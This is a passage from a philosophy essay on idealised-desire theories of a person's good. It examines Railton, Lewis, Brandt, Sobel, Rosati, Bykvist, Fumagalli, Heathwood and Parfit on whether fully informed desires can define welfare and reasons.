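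### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels unwell and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make him feel worse, while water or clear soda would make him feel better.

To explain why water is good for Lonnie, Railton imagines a Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full factual information about himself and his surroundings, and no defects in his reasoning about means to his ends. Railton then asks what this informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, or to seek, if he were going to be in the actual Lonnie's position.

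The detour is necessary because becoming informed changes Lonnie's situation. If he knew everything about his body, he would have no use for a diagnosis, but the actual Lonnie could do with one. A theory based only on what the informed Lonnie wants for himself would wrongly imply that a diagnosis is of no use to the actual Lonnie. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. It consists of defining something by what would happen under certain conditions and overlooking that those conditions would change the thing being defined. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's formula as an attempt to avoid it.

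On Railton's wording, a person's good is what her informed self would want her to want. This also has an odd consequence. Sleep is good for an insomniac, but wanting it badly may keep her awake, so her informed self might want her to sleep but not to want to. Sleep would then be no part of her good. It seems safer to ask what her informed self would want *for* her.

Lonnie's case is persuasive partly because people with very different theories agree about it. The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) stresses that water would make him feel better whatever he believes or wants. Someone who thinks that health is good regardless of desire would also tell him to drink water. A desire-based theorist has to add that feeling better matters because Lonnie wants it, or would want it if he were informed. Presumably he already wants to feel better, and wants the milk at least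 partly because he expects it to help. If so, his informed self can recommend water without having any new intrinsic desires.

### Lewis on valuing

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis starts from the schema that values are the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The schema leaves open who "we" are, what valuing is and which conditions are ideal. Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't desires the drug but doesn't value it.

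For Lewis, conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with what she is evaluating. Someone wondering whether to have children would have to imagine, as completely as anyone can, what living with them would be like. Reading true sentences about parenthood wouldn't be enough. Lewis then considers what she wants to want, which may differ from what she wants. Someone might fully imagine a quiet life, find she doesn't want it, and wish she did.

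Lewis, unlike Brandt, therefore has a reason to ignore Harriet's malice. Harriet doesn't want to want her co-worker's suffering, so by Lewis's definition she doesn't value it. Hugo endorses his desire, so he probably does value his colleague's suffering. That verdict could change only if fuller imagination changed his attitude.

Lewis doesn't claim that such a change would make Hugo more rational. Smith (1989), in the same symposium, quotes him as saying that it won't help to "juggle terms" by treating the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Smith disagrees because he thinks a malignant person fails to respond to good reasons. Lewis's refusal keeps his ideal conditions free of normative standards, but he then can't justify them on the grounds that imagination makes people more reasonable.

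### Three effects of information

All four procedures supply information and then consult the person's attitudes. But information can change attitudes in at least three ways, and some of these changes are much easier to defend as corrections than others.

*Correcting beliefs about means.* Lonnie wants milk because he believes it will make him feel better. The belief is false, so the desire loses its support. We can call this a correction without a theory of value, because the standard is Lonnie's own aim of feeling better. Hubin, who counts only actual intrinsic desires, can therefore treat the milk case as he treats the petrol case.

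*Revealing what an object is like.* In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness. Alfred wants Doggo's happiness for its own sake, so his mistake isn't about means. He would stop caring about Doggo in this way if he knew the truth, because such a robot can't be happy. Sobel's rationale for idealising fits this case well.

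It is more open to dispute than Lonnie's case, however, because Enoch's question of why only accurately directed desires should confer value still applies. The verdict also depends on exactly what Alfred wanted, as with the doomed marriage.

*Weakening or creating intrinsic desires.* Carlsmith's other example is Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. Her passion comes from a wish to impress people, and she would reject it if she knew this. She would be learning a fact about herself, and the cause may be just as she believed. Another activist might discover the same thing about himself, laugh about it and carry on. If learning the truth corrects Betty's desire but not his, the difference seems to lie in what each of them thinks about wanting things for that reason.

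Repeated exposure can also change a desire without correcting anything. Suppose a woman has decided to give a kidney to her brother, and has accurate beliefs about the risks, the pain and the recovery. She then watches genuine close-up film of the operation every evening for a month, and becomes so revolted that she no longer wants to go ahead. It doesn't follow that her earlier desire was a mistake, or that her brother's survival means less to her than she thought.

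A theorist might reply that the film showed her what the operation was like. That may be true if she had imagined something cleaner, but then the defence depends on a gap between what she wanted and what she would have got, so this is a case of revealing the object. If there was no such gap, the film affected her psychologically, and the theorist needs a further argument that it improved her desires.

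Beliefs are different because they can be true or false. If someone sees the evidence and stops believing that milk cures dehydration, the evidence shows that the old belief was wrong. Evidence can't show in the same way that an intrinsic desire was wrong if the desire involved no false belief. Railton himself says in *Moral Realism* that the instrumental conception of rationality, on which reasons to act come from an agent's ends, is the clearest one we have. Instrumental reason can guide how the informed Lonnie pursues his ends. Knowing more may also change those ends, but instrumental reason can't require that change.

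Brandt treats the effect of full information as a correction because, he says, the only possible way to criticise a desire is to show what it would be if evidence and logic had influenced it as much as possible. Sennett objects that Brandt settles a substantive question about rationality by definition. Brandt's procedure shows only how a desire *would* react to the facts, not whether it *should* react that way.

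The kidney donor's revulsion at the sight of surgery may seem an inappropriate response to the facts about saving a brother's life. A theorist who excludes it for that reason adds a normative standard to her ideal condition, because she is judging which responses are appropriate to the facts. If she refuses to add one, she has to accept whatever the exposure produces or find another reason to exclude the revulsion. One possible reason is that the donor herself would not want to be ruled by it, which is how Lewis might handle the case.

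### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

A more modest theory need not ask how a month of vivid exposure would affect someone. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends such a theory for economists and philosophers who evaluate welfare. Fumagalli distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement, from the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He calls the ideal version untenable. The informed version allows for gaps in people's knowledge and some inconsistency, and the amount of information it requires varies with the person and the choice.

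The first two of the five objections Fumagalli answers concern whether informed preferences exist and whether anyone can find out what they are. The economist Robert Sugden and his co-authors argue that economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences are better than the ones the person acts on. They see no psychological basis for believing in such an agent. And if the preferences are only hypothetical, it is unclear why they should matter to the real person's welfare.

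Fumagalli replies that economists can identify informed preferences without any inner agent. His example is a method from Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who treat one option as better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice changes with irrelevant features of the setting, they leave the question open, unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake. A choice is a mistake in this sense if she misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen something else. The method corrects misunderstandings, which is much easier to justify than changing the things someone wants for their own sake.

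Other critics say that people's preferences conflict so much that nobody can tell which are informed. Fumagalli thinks these critics exaggerate. Economists can often build on the consistent core of a person's choices. They can also use eye-tracking to check whether she looked at the options, or factual questions to check whether she understood them. If the amount she would pay for something depends on how it is described, economists can report a range of amounts.

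He concedes that these reconstructions usually depend on evaluative assumptions about welfare, and explains that the concept of welfare mixes description with evaluation. An economist may be able to accept this, but someone who hoped to define a person's good in purely non-normative terms has more reason to worry, at least if the assumptions are about what is good for people.

The third objection matters most for a desire-based theory. Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman deny that preferring something makes it good for you, however well informed the preference is. Fumagalli answers that a defender needn't list everything welfare consists in, and can allow that satisfying a preference sometimes contributes to welfare through the feeling of satisfaction it brings. He adds that every theory of welfare has disputed cases, and that many cases aren't in dispute.

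These points make the theory harder to refute, but they don't explain why informed preferences *make* things good. Fumagalli argues that preferences should be informed and consistent because satisfying such preferences tends to bring "higher welfare-relevant payoffs". People who act on false information miss their own goals, and people with intransitive preferences are vulnerable to a sure loss. If the payoffs are the person's own goals, these requirements mostly correct her choice of means, which is hardly controversial. If the payoffs are benefits that don't depend on her preferences, the argument shows only that informed preferences track her good.

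Hausman would accept tracking. He and Michael McPherson think preferences are evidence of what is good for people who seek their own benefit and are good judges of it. Fumagalli responds that these conditions often fail, and that it is hard to tell how reliable this evidence is if we don't have a theory of welfare. This is a problem for economists who want to stay neutral about what welfare is, but it doesn't show that preferences are more than evidence.

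The fourth objection is that economists mean different things by "preference". Some treat preferences as summaries of choices and others as mental attitudes. Fumagalli thinks they can use different conceptions for different purposes, as long as they say which they are using and defend it. He also leaves room for disagreement about whether to exclude malicious preferences on moral grounds, as Harsanyi proposed, so his defence doesn't settle what to do about Hugo.

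The last objection is that economists should give up preferences and look to the more fundamental desires from which deliberation begins. Johanna Thoma has argued that reasoning shouldn't change these desires, and that less fundamental attitudes can be mistaken in light of them. Fumagalli replies that deliberation may start from a desire that is still open to revision. He is right, but a theorist who counts such a revision as a correction still has to explain what was wrong with the original desire.

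## Can one person be fully informed, and would her desires speak for us?

Brandt, Railton and Lewis all assumed that someone could, at least in principle, take in every relevant fact, and that she would then want something definite. Between 1988 and 1995, four philosophers attacked that assumption in different ways. If they are right, full-information theories face a further problem besides the survival of some bad desires. There may be no such thing as being fully informed, or there may be many ways of being so, each leading to different desires.

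### One set of facts, many presentations

Brandt required his patient to represent the facts to himself vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objected that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they are presented. Someone may want an operation after reading that ninety in every hundred people survive it, but not after reading that ten in every hundred die, though she has learned the same thing both times. Asking for the more vivid version doesn't help, because a photograph, a table of figures and a survivor's story can all be vivid and may still affect her desires differently.

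Loeb (1995) raised the same objection in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Some of his cases are like the petrol bottle. A thirsty man would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged would stop wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In another case, a philosopher who would like to become a lifeguard would be less keen if he knew that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

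Presentation hardly matters in the first two cases, since any clear statement of the fact will do. The lifeguard's case is different because he wants to know how much the money matters to him. He could read the salary as a figure, picture the flat it would pay for, or picture the beach on a morning when he would otherwise be marking essays. All of these are accurate, but his answer may depend on which of them he considers longest.

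He cannot look at all of them, because there is no end to the accurate pictures. He also has to look at them in some order and for some length of time. Giving each picture equal time would not solve this, because the result would depend on how we count pictures. For example, ten views of the beach and one of the bank statement would favour the beach.

Loeb had more practical worries too, which the blogger Gwern summarises in *Against utilitarianism*. Learning enough might take several lifetimes, and new information could keep overturning old judgements. Loeb also thought Brandt's restriction to the science of the person's own day made her good depend implausibly on when she lived. By that standard, a desire for equally deadly cigarettes could have been rational in 1900 and irrational a century later.

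Gwern answers that long study is a problem for humans but needn't be one for an ideal agent. He rejects appeals to the laws of psychology, because physics allows many other kinds of mind. That may be so, but the less the ideal agent's mind resembles a human one, the harder it is to explain why her desires should count as ours.

### Knowing every life at first hand

An informed person has to know what each of her possible lives is like before she can say which would be best for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considered how she might learn this and concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable.

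She might rely on reports of lives she has not lived, but Sobel objects that we can evaluate some lives only by living them. Anton Tupa disagrees in a doctoral thesis discussed in *Against utilitarianism*. He thinks a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person who lives it. His view has some merit, because a reliable report that you would love pineapple is a good reason to try it. But that report is useful only as information about how you would feel when you ate it. If such reports settle the ranking of lives, the ranking depends on the attitudes you would have in each life, and we no longer need a separate informed judge.

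She might instead live the lives one after another and remember them. But her memories of the earlier lives would change the later ones. She couldn't experience a first kiss, for example, if she remembered a thousand others. To live a life as the actual person would, she would have to live it without what she knows about the rest.

The model that Sobel finds most plausible adds amnesia. The idealised person lives each life, forgets it before the next one begins, and recovers all the memories at the end, so that earlier lives don't spoil experiences such as a first kiss. Sobel's objection, as the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author explain it in a blog post on ideal-adviser theories, is that suddenly recalling a life from one point of view may be very unlike living it from another. Someone who remembers being a concert pianist, a hermit and a head of state may recall a child's delight in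 her first bicycle as trivial. Her memory could be accurate in every detail and still not convey what the bicycle was like to a child who had nothing to compare it with.

Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her would go mad, in which case the stipulation rules out every suitable adviser. If she does stay sane, she may see the actual person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that the person would be better off dead. Gwern calls both suggestions obvious anthropomorphisms, and they do depend on guesses about how an extraordinary being would cope. The problem about recall is harder to dismiss, because it would arise even if she coped well.

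Gwern's main reply is that Sobel's argument needs the premise that the judge must never err. Without that premise, an adviser with amnesia can contradict herself now and then. Stephen Campbell argues similarly in a master's thesis, where he accepts a ranking of lives that is accurate but not perfectly precise. He points out that people can't compare ice cream flavours perfectly either.

This reply is sensible if the adviser's job is to estimate something. It is much less help to someone who holds that a person's good *is* what her informed self wants for her, because on that view there is no separate fact about her good for the adviser to get slightly wrong. The adviser could be wrong about what a life is like, but then she isn't fully informed, and the theory so far gives no reason why her desires should settle anything.

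### Would she still speak for you?

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view from which someone could take in all her possible lives, together with the outlook she would have in each. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Her first objection is that even if someone could take this view, the changes that would let her absorb so much information may break that connection.

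Kurt Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrates this with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self has to empathise with them to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care about her empathetic self's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would want her to.

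The case also shows how hard it is to separate learning from a change of character. A theorist can say that the woman has simply missed a fact about her friends. But if she can take in that fact only by acquiring empathy, she gains a new concern along with the knowledge, and we can't tell which changed her mind. Full information may therefore require her to become kinder, even though the phrase contains no normative word.

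Rosati isn't sure how far her objection goes. According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati allows that the informed self could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that her standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a bird's-eye view. But Rosati warns that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that we can't rule out her acquiring repugnant traits.

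Rosati also complains that these theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so handle badly the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can treat a person's ideals as part of those motivations. This helps if the blunt woman would like to be more considerate, since her empathetic self then speaks for something she already cares about, but not if she is content as she is.

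Rosati's second objection is that nobody could occupy the fully informed standpoint. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes your tastes, unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because it means cultivating some sensibilities or stifling them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so much of a chameleon, as Norlin puts it, that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin seems right that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and shows only that attempts to imagine one run into vexing problems. But even an unproved doubt about whether the adviser would have definite preferences is serious, because the theory needs her to have them.

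Carlsmith suspects that anyone with full information would be more like a god than like a well-travelled human. He imagines being advised by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This adviser's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something humans have no concept of. The adviser says it is kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the adviser gravely tells him that this would be a mistake of ridiculous severity.

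By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with the adviser if he went through the process that produced her. This is weak evidence in her favour, because brainwashed people also agree with what they have been taught. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if fully informed. We could perhaps build a vast mind by starting with an ant, but it would be odd to let that mind decide what is good for the ant. Unlike ants, people have reflective concerns that an adviser could share, but it is unclear whether she would still share them after expanding to the size of a galaxy.

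In Railton's version, the adviser says what she wants for the actual person, which makes the gap easier to see. Shemmer supposes that she wants leisure for herself and hard work for you, which might show only that she wishes you ill. He thinks we are really asking her to adjust what she wants for herself to your circumstances, and that she needs some standard for deciding which adjustments are right. He also imagines an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. From her new standpoint, it is desirable that you convert too, but the same facts also permit you to refuse.

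### Lives that change the judge

Even if an adviser could understand every life, a person's preferences may depend on which life she leads. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can either take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever he chooses, he will come to prefer it. In another case, a bachelor knows that he will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't.

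Bykvist represents such cases with a grid. Each row gives the attitudes the person would have in one life, with positive numbers for favouring a life, negative numbers for disfavouring it and zero for neutrality. The philosopher's choice might look like this:

| | Attitude to the philosopher's life | Attitude to the fiddler's life |
|---|---|---|
| If he becomes a philosopher | 0 | −2 |
| If he becomes a fiddler | 6 | 8 |

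We can't use his preferences to say which life is better for him until we know which row to read. Bykvist sees little reason to expect full information to make the rows agree, since what an informed person wants still depends on her psychological make-up.

It might work in some cases. If the bachelor knew that he wouldn't favour marriage once he was married, he might see no point in it. But this assumes that he wants to be married only if he will go on wanting it, and personal ideals usually don't have that condition. Someone who believes that marriage is sacred doesn't believe that it is sacred only while he approves of it. Bykvist himself wants to be honest in the future, including a future in which he has become dishonest.

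A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal desires as those of someone who knows all the evaluative facts and cares only about what is objectively desirable. Bykvist replies that ideal desires would then be an "idle wheel", which is the clearest form of premise 4 of the dilemma.

Bykvist finds a further problem by changing the grid. Suppose the top row stays the same, but as a fiddler the man would rate the philosopher's life at 8 and the fiddler's at 6. Now he would prefer the philosopher's life whichever life he led, so it seems better for him. Yet he would be indifferent to the philosopher's life if he led it, and would favour the fiddler's life if he led that. If favouring a life is what makes it good, only the fiddler's life is good for him, and a life that isn't good can't be better than one that is. So a theorist can't hold both that people's preferences determine what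 is better for them and that their positive attitudes determine what is good for them.

His own solution is to ask how the person would feel about each life if he were leading it, and to compare the answers. In the table, we compare the 0 at the top left with the 8 at the bottom right, so the fiddler's life is better. Like Lin's theory, this solution needs no judge who knows every life, and it has the same problem with the cult. It also requires us to compare the strength of attitudes across the person's possible selves.

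### What picks the route?

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and wonders whether her ideal reflection includes reading it. She now thinks of it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a more compelling way to live.

She can't settle the matter by learning the facts about the novel, because she already knows what it would do to her. Reading everything else as well doesn't solve the problem either, since the order may matter. Carlsmith points out that the order of real people's experiences often shapes their values. Someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the same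 books later and found them cold. The outcome of ideal reflection could also depend on order, even if everyone ends up with the same facts.

Sobel found a related difficulty. A person's outlook changes over her life, so her informed self for today and her informed self for next year may give conflicting advice. Picking one looks ad hoc, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

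The theorist therefore needs a criterion for selecting a presentation, an order and a self. If she selects the presentation that gives each fact its proper weight, she has introduced a normative standard, and probably a substantive one, since someone who knows how much weight each fact deserves already knows a good deal about what is worth wanting.

A more neutral criterion, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This counts against an orator who could convince you of anything. But people would also have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, and few would disown their actual attachment for that reason. The criterion also doesn't exclude the novel, because the novel's effect depends on its content.

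Accuracy is a better candidate, and Sobel's later defence of idealising supports it. It rules out a film that exaggerates the blood in an operation. But it doesn't determine whether to present the survival rate or the death rate, since both are accurate, or in which order someone should read the same true books.

The theorist could also stipulate an order, such as oldest facts first. This would keep condition C free of normative terms and pass the independence test. But the theory would then resemble the view that privileges what a person wants on Tuesdays, because the order has no connection with her concerns. The theorist might instead let each person choose the order, but people can be undecided about that too, or choose badly.

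So the claim that full information is a disguised normative standard is too strong. But Enoch's demand for a rationale now applies to every detail of the idealising process, as well as to the decision to idealise.

### Less information, agreement or indeterminacy

The simplest reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about a person's options. If it meant everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Someone in these conditions doesn't need to have experienced many different lives or to have greater mental capacities, and the actual person can recognise her as a calmer version of herself.

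This answers Sobel, and much of Rosati's worry about authority. A desire-based theorist can say which facts matter without relying on a view about what is valuable. The thirsty man wants to stay alive, so the poison in the glass is relevant to something he already wants. But how facts are presented remains a problem, since it arose even with a single fact about a single operation. The lifeguard's case is no easier. He cares about both money and the beach, so the salary is relevant, but its relevance doesn't determine how much it should count. And if "available" means available at the time, the problem of the smoker of 1900 returns.

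Another reply is that the route to full information doesn't matter if every route produces the same desires. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his informed selves would devote themselves to maximising helium or eating bricks, and a person's informed selves may broadly agree on ordinary things such as friendship and freedom from pain. Agreement among one person's possible selves is compatible with the variation test, since another person's selves might agree on something else.

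But a theorist who appeals to agreement has to say whose agreement counts. A blow to the head can make people want almost anything, so some ways of acquiring a desire have to be excluded. crazy88 and a co-author propose a parliament in which versions of a person who have developed along different paths vote and trade with one another. They admit that if most of her possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". They recommend the parliament as a way of finding out roughly what someone values, but concede that it may not be adequate as an account of what makes things valuable. To serve as such an account, it would need rules for choosing members that are justified independently of the vote.

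Agreement might also have a bad cause. Carlsmith wonders whether some idea could take over all of his possible selves on the way to full information, whatever they did to avoid it. They would then all agree, and a theorist who relies on agreement alone would have to call what they agreed on his good.

The theorist could also accept that there is sometimes no answer about which life is better. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* argues that a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. If some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two may be incomparable. Other comparisons would still be easy. Another commenter has no trouble preferring a day with a good book to a day of being beaten up by angry baboons.

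This is the most promising of the replies, and it is plausible about the fiddler. Perhaps there really is no fact about whether he would be better off in Oxford. But how much remains determinate depends on which routes are eligible. Suppose the theorist says:

> X is determinately good for A if and only if, and because, A would want X after every eligible route to full information.

Each route she adds can shorten the list of determinate goods but never lengthen it. She has to justify her selection if she admits very few routes, but very little may remain on the list if she admits nearly all of them. If even one route led Hugo to pity his colleague, the colleague's suffering would not be determinately good for him. Likewise, if reading a novel on one route ended an altruist's concern for others, their welfare would drop off the altruist's list.

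## Which bad desires can survive full information?

A theorist who has settled which facts a person must grasp, in what form and in what order, still has to address premise 3 of the dilemma, that some possible person's bad desires survive any non-normative condition. People object to desires on different grounds, and each kind of bad desire makes a different claim hard to accept.

| What seems wrong | Example | What the theory seems to imply |
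|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | Hugo wants his colleague to suffer | Hugo has a reason to make him suffer |
| Self-destructiveness | A man doesn't care that he will be in agony next month | He has no reason now to prevent it |
| Pointlessness | A man wants only to count blades of grass | Counting grass is what is best for him |
| Adaptation to deprivation | A woman no longer wants the schooling she can't have | She loses nothing by going without it |

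Cruelty and indifference to agony mainly embarrass theories of reasons, while pointless and adapted desires mainly embarrass theories of well-being.

### The Humean argument

David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A preference, as he saw it, contains nothing for the facts to contradict. An argument for premise 3 on these lines runs as follows:

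1. To know and vividly grasp the facts is to have accurate beliefs and to imagine accurately what things are like.
2. No set of accurate beliefs and imaginings entails that a person has a given intrinsic desire, or that she lacks it.
3. So for any intrinsic desire that doesn't depend on a false belief, there could be a fully informed person who has it.
4. Some cruel, self-destructive and pointless desires don't depend on false beliefs.
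5. So there could be a fully informed person who has such a desire.

Step 2 needs a small exception, because a person can't know that she wants revenge unless she does. But this knowledge only describes her desire and doesn't correct it.

A critic would do better to challenge step 1. Perhaps nobody can vividly grasp another person's pain without wanting to relieve it, much as Norlin's blunt woman seemed to need empathy to understand her friends' discomfort. But a torturer who enjoys his work needs a good idea of what his victim is feeling, and a more vivid idea might increase his enjoyment. The critic could reply that the torturer doesn't *really* appreciate the pain, because anyone who did would want it to stop. But then "appreciating" pain means responding to it as one should, which makes the condition normative.

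The argument seems sound, but it shows only that Hugo's desire could survive full information, not that it would, in him or anyone else. Whether it would is a psychological question, and people do sometimes soften when they learn more about someone they hate. Premise 3 needs only the possibility, though, because an idealised-preference theory is meant to explain what makes things good for anyone who could exist, just as a definition of "triangle" has to cover triangles nobody has drawn.

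### What Brandt's therapy leaves in place

Brandt said more about the psychology than other full-information theorists did, and his account gives little reason to expect bad desires to disappear. In a passage that Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he says that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeatedly bringing the facts to mind "would actually diminish it". He added this condition to keep the theory realistic.

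Piper objects that the restriction is empty, because what *would* diminish a desire still depends on what is conceivable. But Brandt could mean a hypothetical course of therapy for an actual person, subject to the actual laws of learning. On that reading, how firmly the desire became fixed in childhood matters a great deal.

Brandt's therapy suits a case like the childhood dog bite, where the facts contradict what the person learned to expect. Suppose Hugo learned as a boy to enjoy seeing his rivals in trouble. When he follows the instructions and pictures his colleague's misery vividly, he enjoys it again. He is rehearsing the association that produced the desire, so the therapy may well strengthen the desire. Other early desires might be weak enough to fade in principle, but only after more repetitions than anyone has time for.

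In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper makes a related criticism of Brandt's argument that people who had undergone his therapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. She argues that the choice depends mainly on their already being benevolent. If she is right, we can't count on the therapy to make anyone kinder.

### Does Hugo benefit from getting what he wants?

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, would say that he does. Heathwood defends a theory that counts actual desires, but an idealiser can use the same defence if their ideal condition leaves Hugo's desire in place. The test case, from Fred Feldman, is a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and devotes his life to a successful campaign of terror. Heathwood accepts that things are going well for him, but it doesn't follow that this is a good state of affairs, that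 it is permissible for him to do what he wants, or that anyone should let him. His life may also rank very low in virtue, dignity or achievement even though it is going well for him.

This is a reasonable defence of a theory of well-being. Another of Heathwood's arguments is less convincing. He says the case outrages us partly because such a horrible person is well off, and that a theory which denied that he is well off couldn't explain the injustice. But we might be outraged that the terrorist is enjoying himself and getting away with it, whether or not his enjoyment is good for him.

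It is harder to keep reasons out of the account. Heathwood thinks that if something would be good for a person, that gives *her* a reason to bring it about. He therefore accepts that the terrorist has a reason to do what he does, but denies that everyone else has a reason to help. He thinks only what is good overall gives everyone a reason, and what is good overall may depend on whether people deserve their well-being. So Hugo has a reason to make his colleague suffer, but his friends needn't have any reason to assist him. (A utilitarian who just adds up everyone's benefits can't say this, which is one motive for excluding malicious preferences from the sum.) The position is consistent, but many people will find it hard to believe that Hugo has any reason at all, even one that other considerations easily outweigh.

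Heathwood's other strategy is to explain the harm in a desire in terms of the person's other desires, as he did with the cherry pie. He also applies it to the idea that some desires are alien to a person's "true self". He takes this to mean that they conflict with many of her other desires.

This doesn't fully deal with Harriet, even though her malice conflicts with her wish to be free of it. Merely having the malicious desire frustrates that wish, whether her co-worker suffers or flourishes. So her co-worker's suffering makes Harriet no worse off in this respect, unless she also wants her co-worker to be all right or will feel guilty afterwards.

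Heathwood also counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when she gets what she wanted. If Harriet stops wanting her co-worker to suffer as soon as she sees her in tears, the suffering does Harriet no good. People often stop wanting revenge once they get it, but whether Harriet does depends on how she happens to react. Hugo approves of his malice and may still want and enjoy the harm when it happens.

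### Would informed people really be cruel?

A theorist might concede all this about possible people but say that real people, if fully informed, would rarely want others to suffer. Carlsmith describes an ambitious version of this reply in *Subjectivism and moral authority*. A subjectivist once told him that what the Nazis did was wrong because informed and reflective versions of them would not have endorsed it. As he remembers it, she thought the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security and were pursuing it in a very confused way.

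Carlsmith objects that this is "very contingent" even if true, and doubts that our condemnation depends on it. A perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants only to maximise suffering, would not be making this mistake. The subjectivist may still be right about a good deal of actual cruelty, since people often believe false things about those they hate. By stipulation, Hugo has no such belief about his colleague. Harriet might lose her malice if she learned more, and the theory would then stop counting it. But she already objects to her malice, and her objection doesn't depend on expecting to learn something that will end it.

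Carlsmith also imagines coming across a group of men beating up a homeless man for fun, and telling them to stop. This is a demand, whereas telling them that they would regret the beating if they understood better would be advice. And if Bob refuses chemotherapy that would serve his own aims, his mistake doesn't entitle other people to give him orders. So even if Hugo would lose his desire on learning the facts, his mistake about what he wants wouldn't explain why others may demand that he leave his colleague alone.

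Theories of objective value can have this weakness too. Carlsmith points out that if pleasure were objectively the only value, telling the men that they were failing to maximise it wouldn't explain the authority of "stop" either.

### The agony argument

Parfit imagines knowing that some future event will cause him a period of agony, and having no desire to avoid it even after ideal deliberation. He argues that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, but subjective theories imply that in this case he would have none, so we should reject those theories. Hugo's case makes a desire-based theory seem to give people too many reasons, but here it seems to give too few. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, thinks this implication is harder to accept than the familiar one that some people would have no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that morality gives people reasons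 only if they happen to have suitable concerns, but it would be much stranger to say the same about agony.

A subjectivist might reply that a sensation isn't agony unless the person badly wants it to stop. Parfit agrees, but the man won't have that desire until the agony begins. A desire theory of well-being can appeal to the later desire to explain why the agony will be bad for him. Parfit aims the argument at theories of reasons that count only what the man would want now.

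Sobel concedes that information may not be enough. Like Sidgwick, he thinks an accurate impression of the agony would do much to cure most actual cases. But he grants that someone could have such an impression and still not be moved, as we would expect from the Humean argument. The concession matters because Sobel is a prominent defender of idealising.

He responds by requiring more of ideal deliberation than information. His Reasons Transfer Principle holds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to make it easier to get later. The man will have a reason to escape the agony when it comes, so he has a reason now to prevent it, whatever he currently feels about it.

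Parfit argues that subjectivists can't use such principles, because they would then be telling people what to care about. Sobel replies that his principle gives no guidance until a person has started to care about one thing rather than another for no particular reason. It then requires her to pursue those concerns effectively over time. By contrast, a principle that everyone has a reason to help people in distress applies whatever a person cares about. He adds that if a view with his principle still doesn't count as subjectivism, subjectivists should give up the label and accept the view, since all our reasons would still derive from concerns we have no reason to have.

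One objection, which goes back to Thomas Nagel, is that if I must take account of what my future self will care about, even though I don't care about it now, it seems arbitrary not to require the same for what other people care about. Sobel answers that an agent exists over time, so her later concerns are her own, while other people's are not. Another objection is that if future desires count, past ones should too, so a man of fifty would have a reason to drive a fire engine because he wanted to when he was five. But under the principle, a future reason counts now only if the person will really have it. If ultimate reasons come only from what someone wants at a time for that same time, the boy's desire gives the man no reason to drive a fire engine at fifty, so the boy had no such reason to prepare for.

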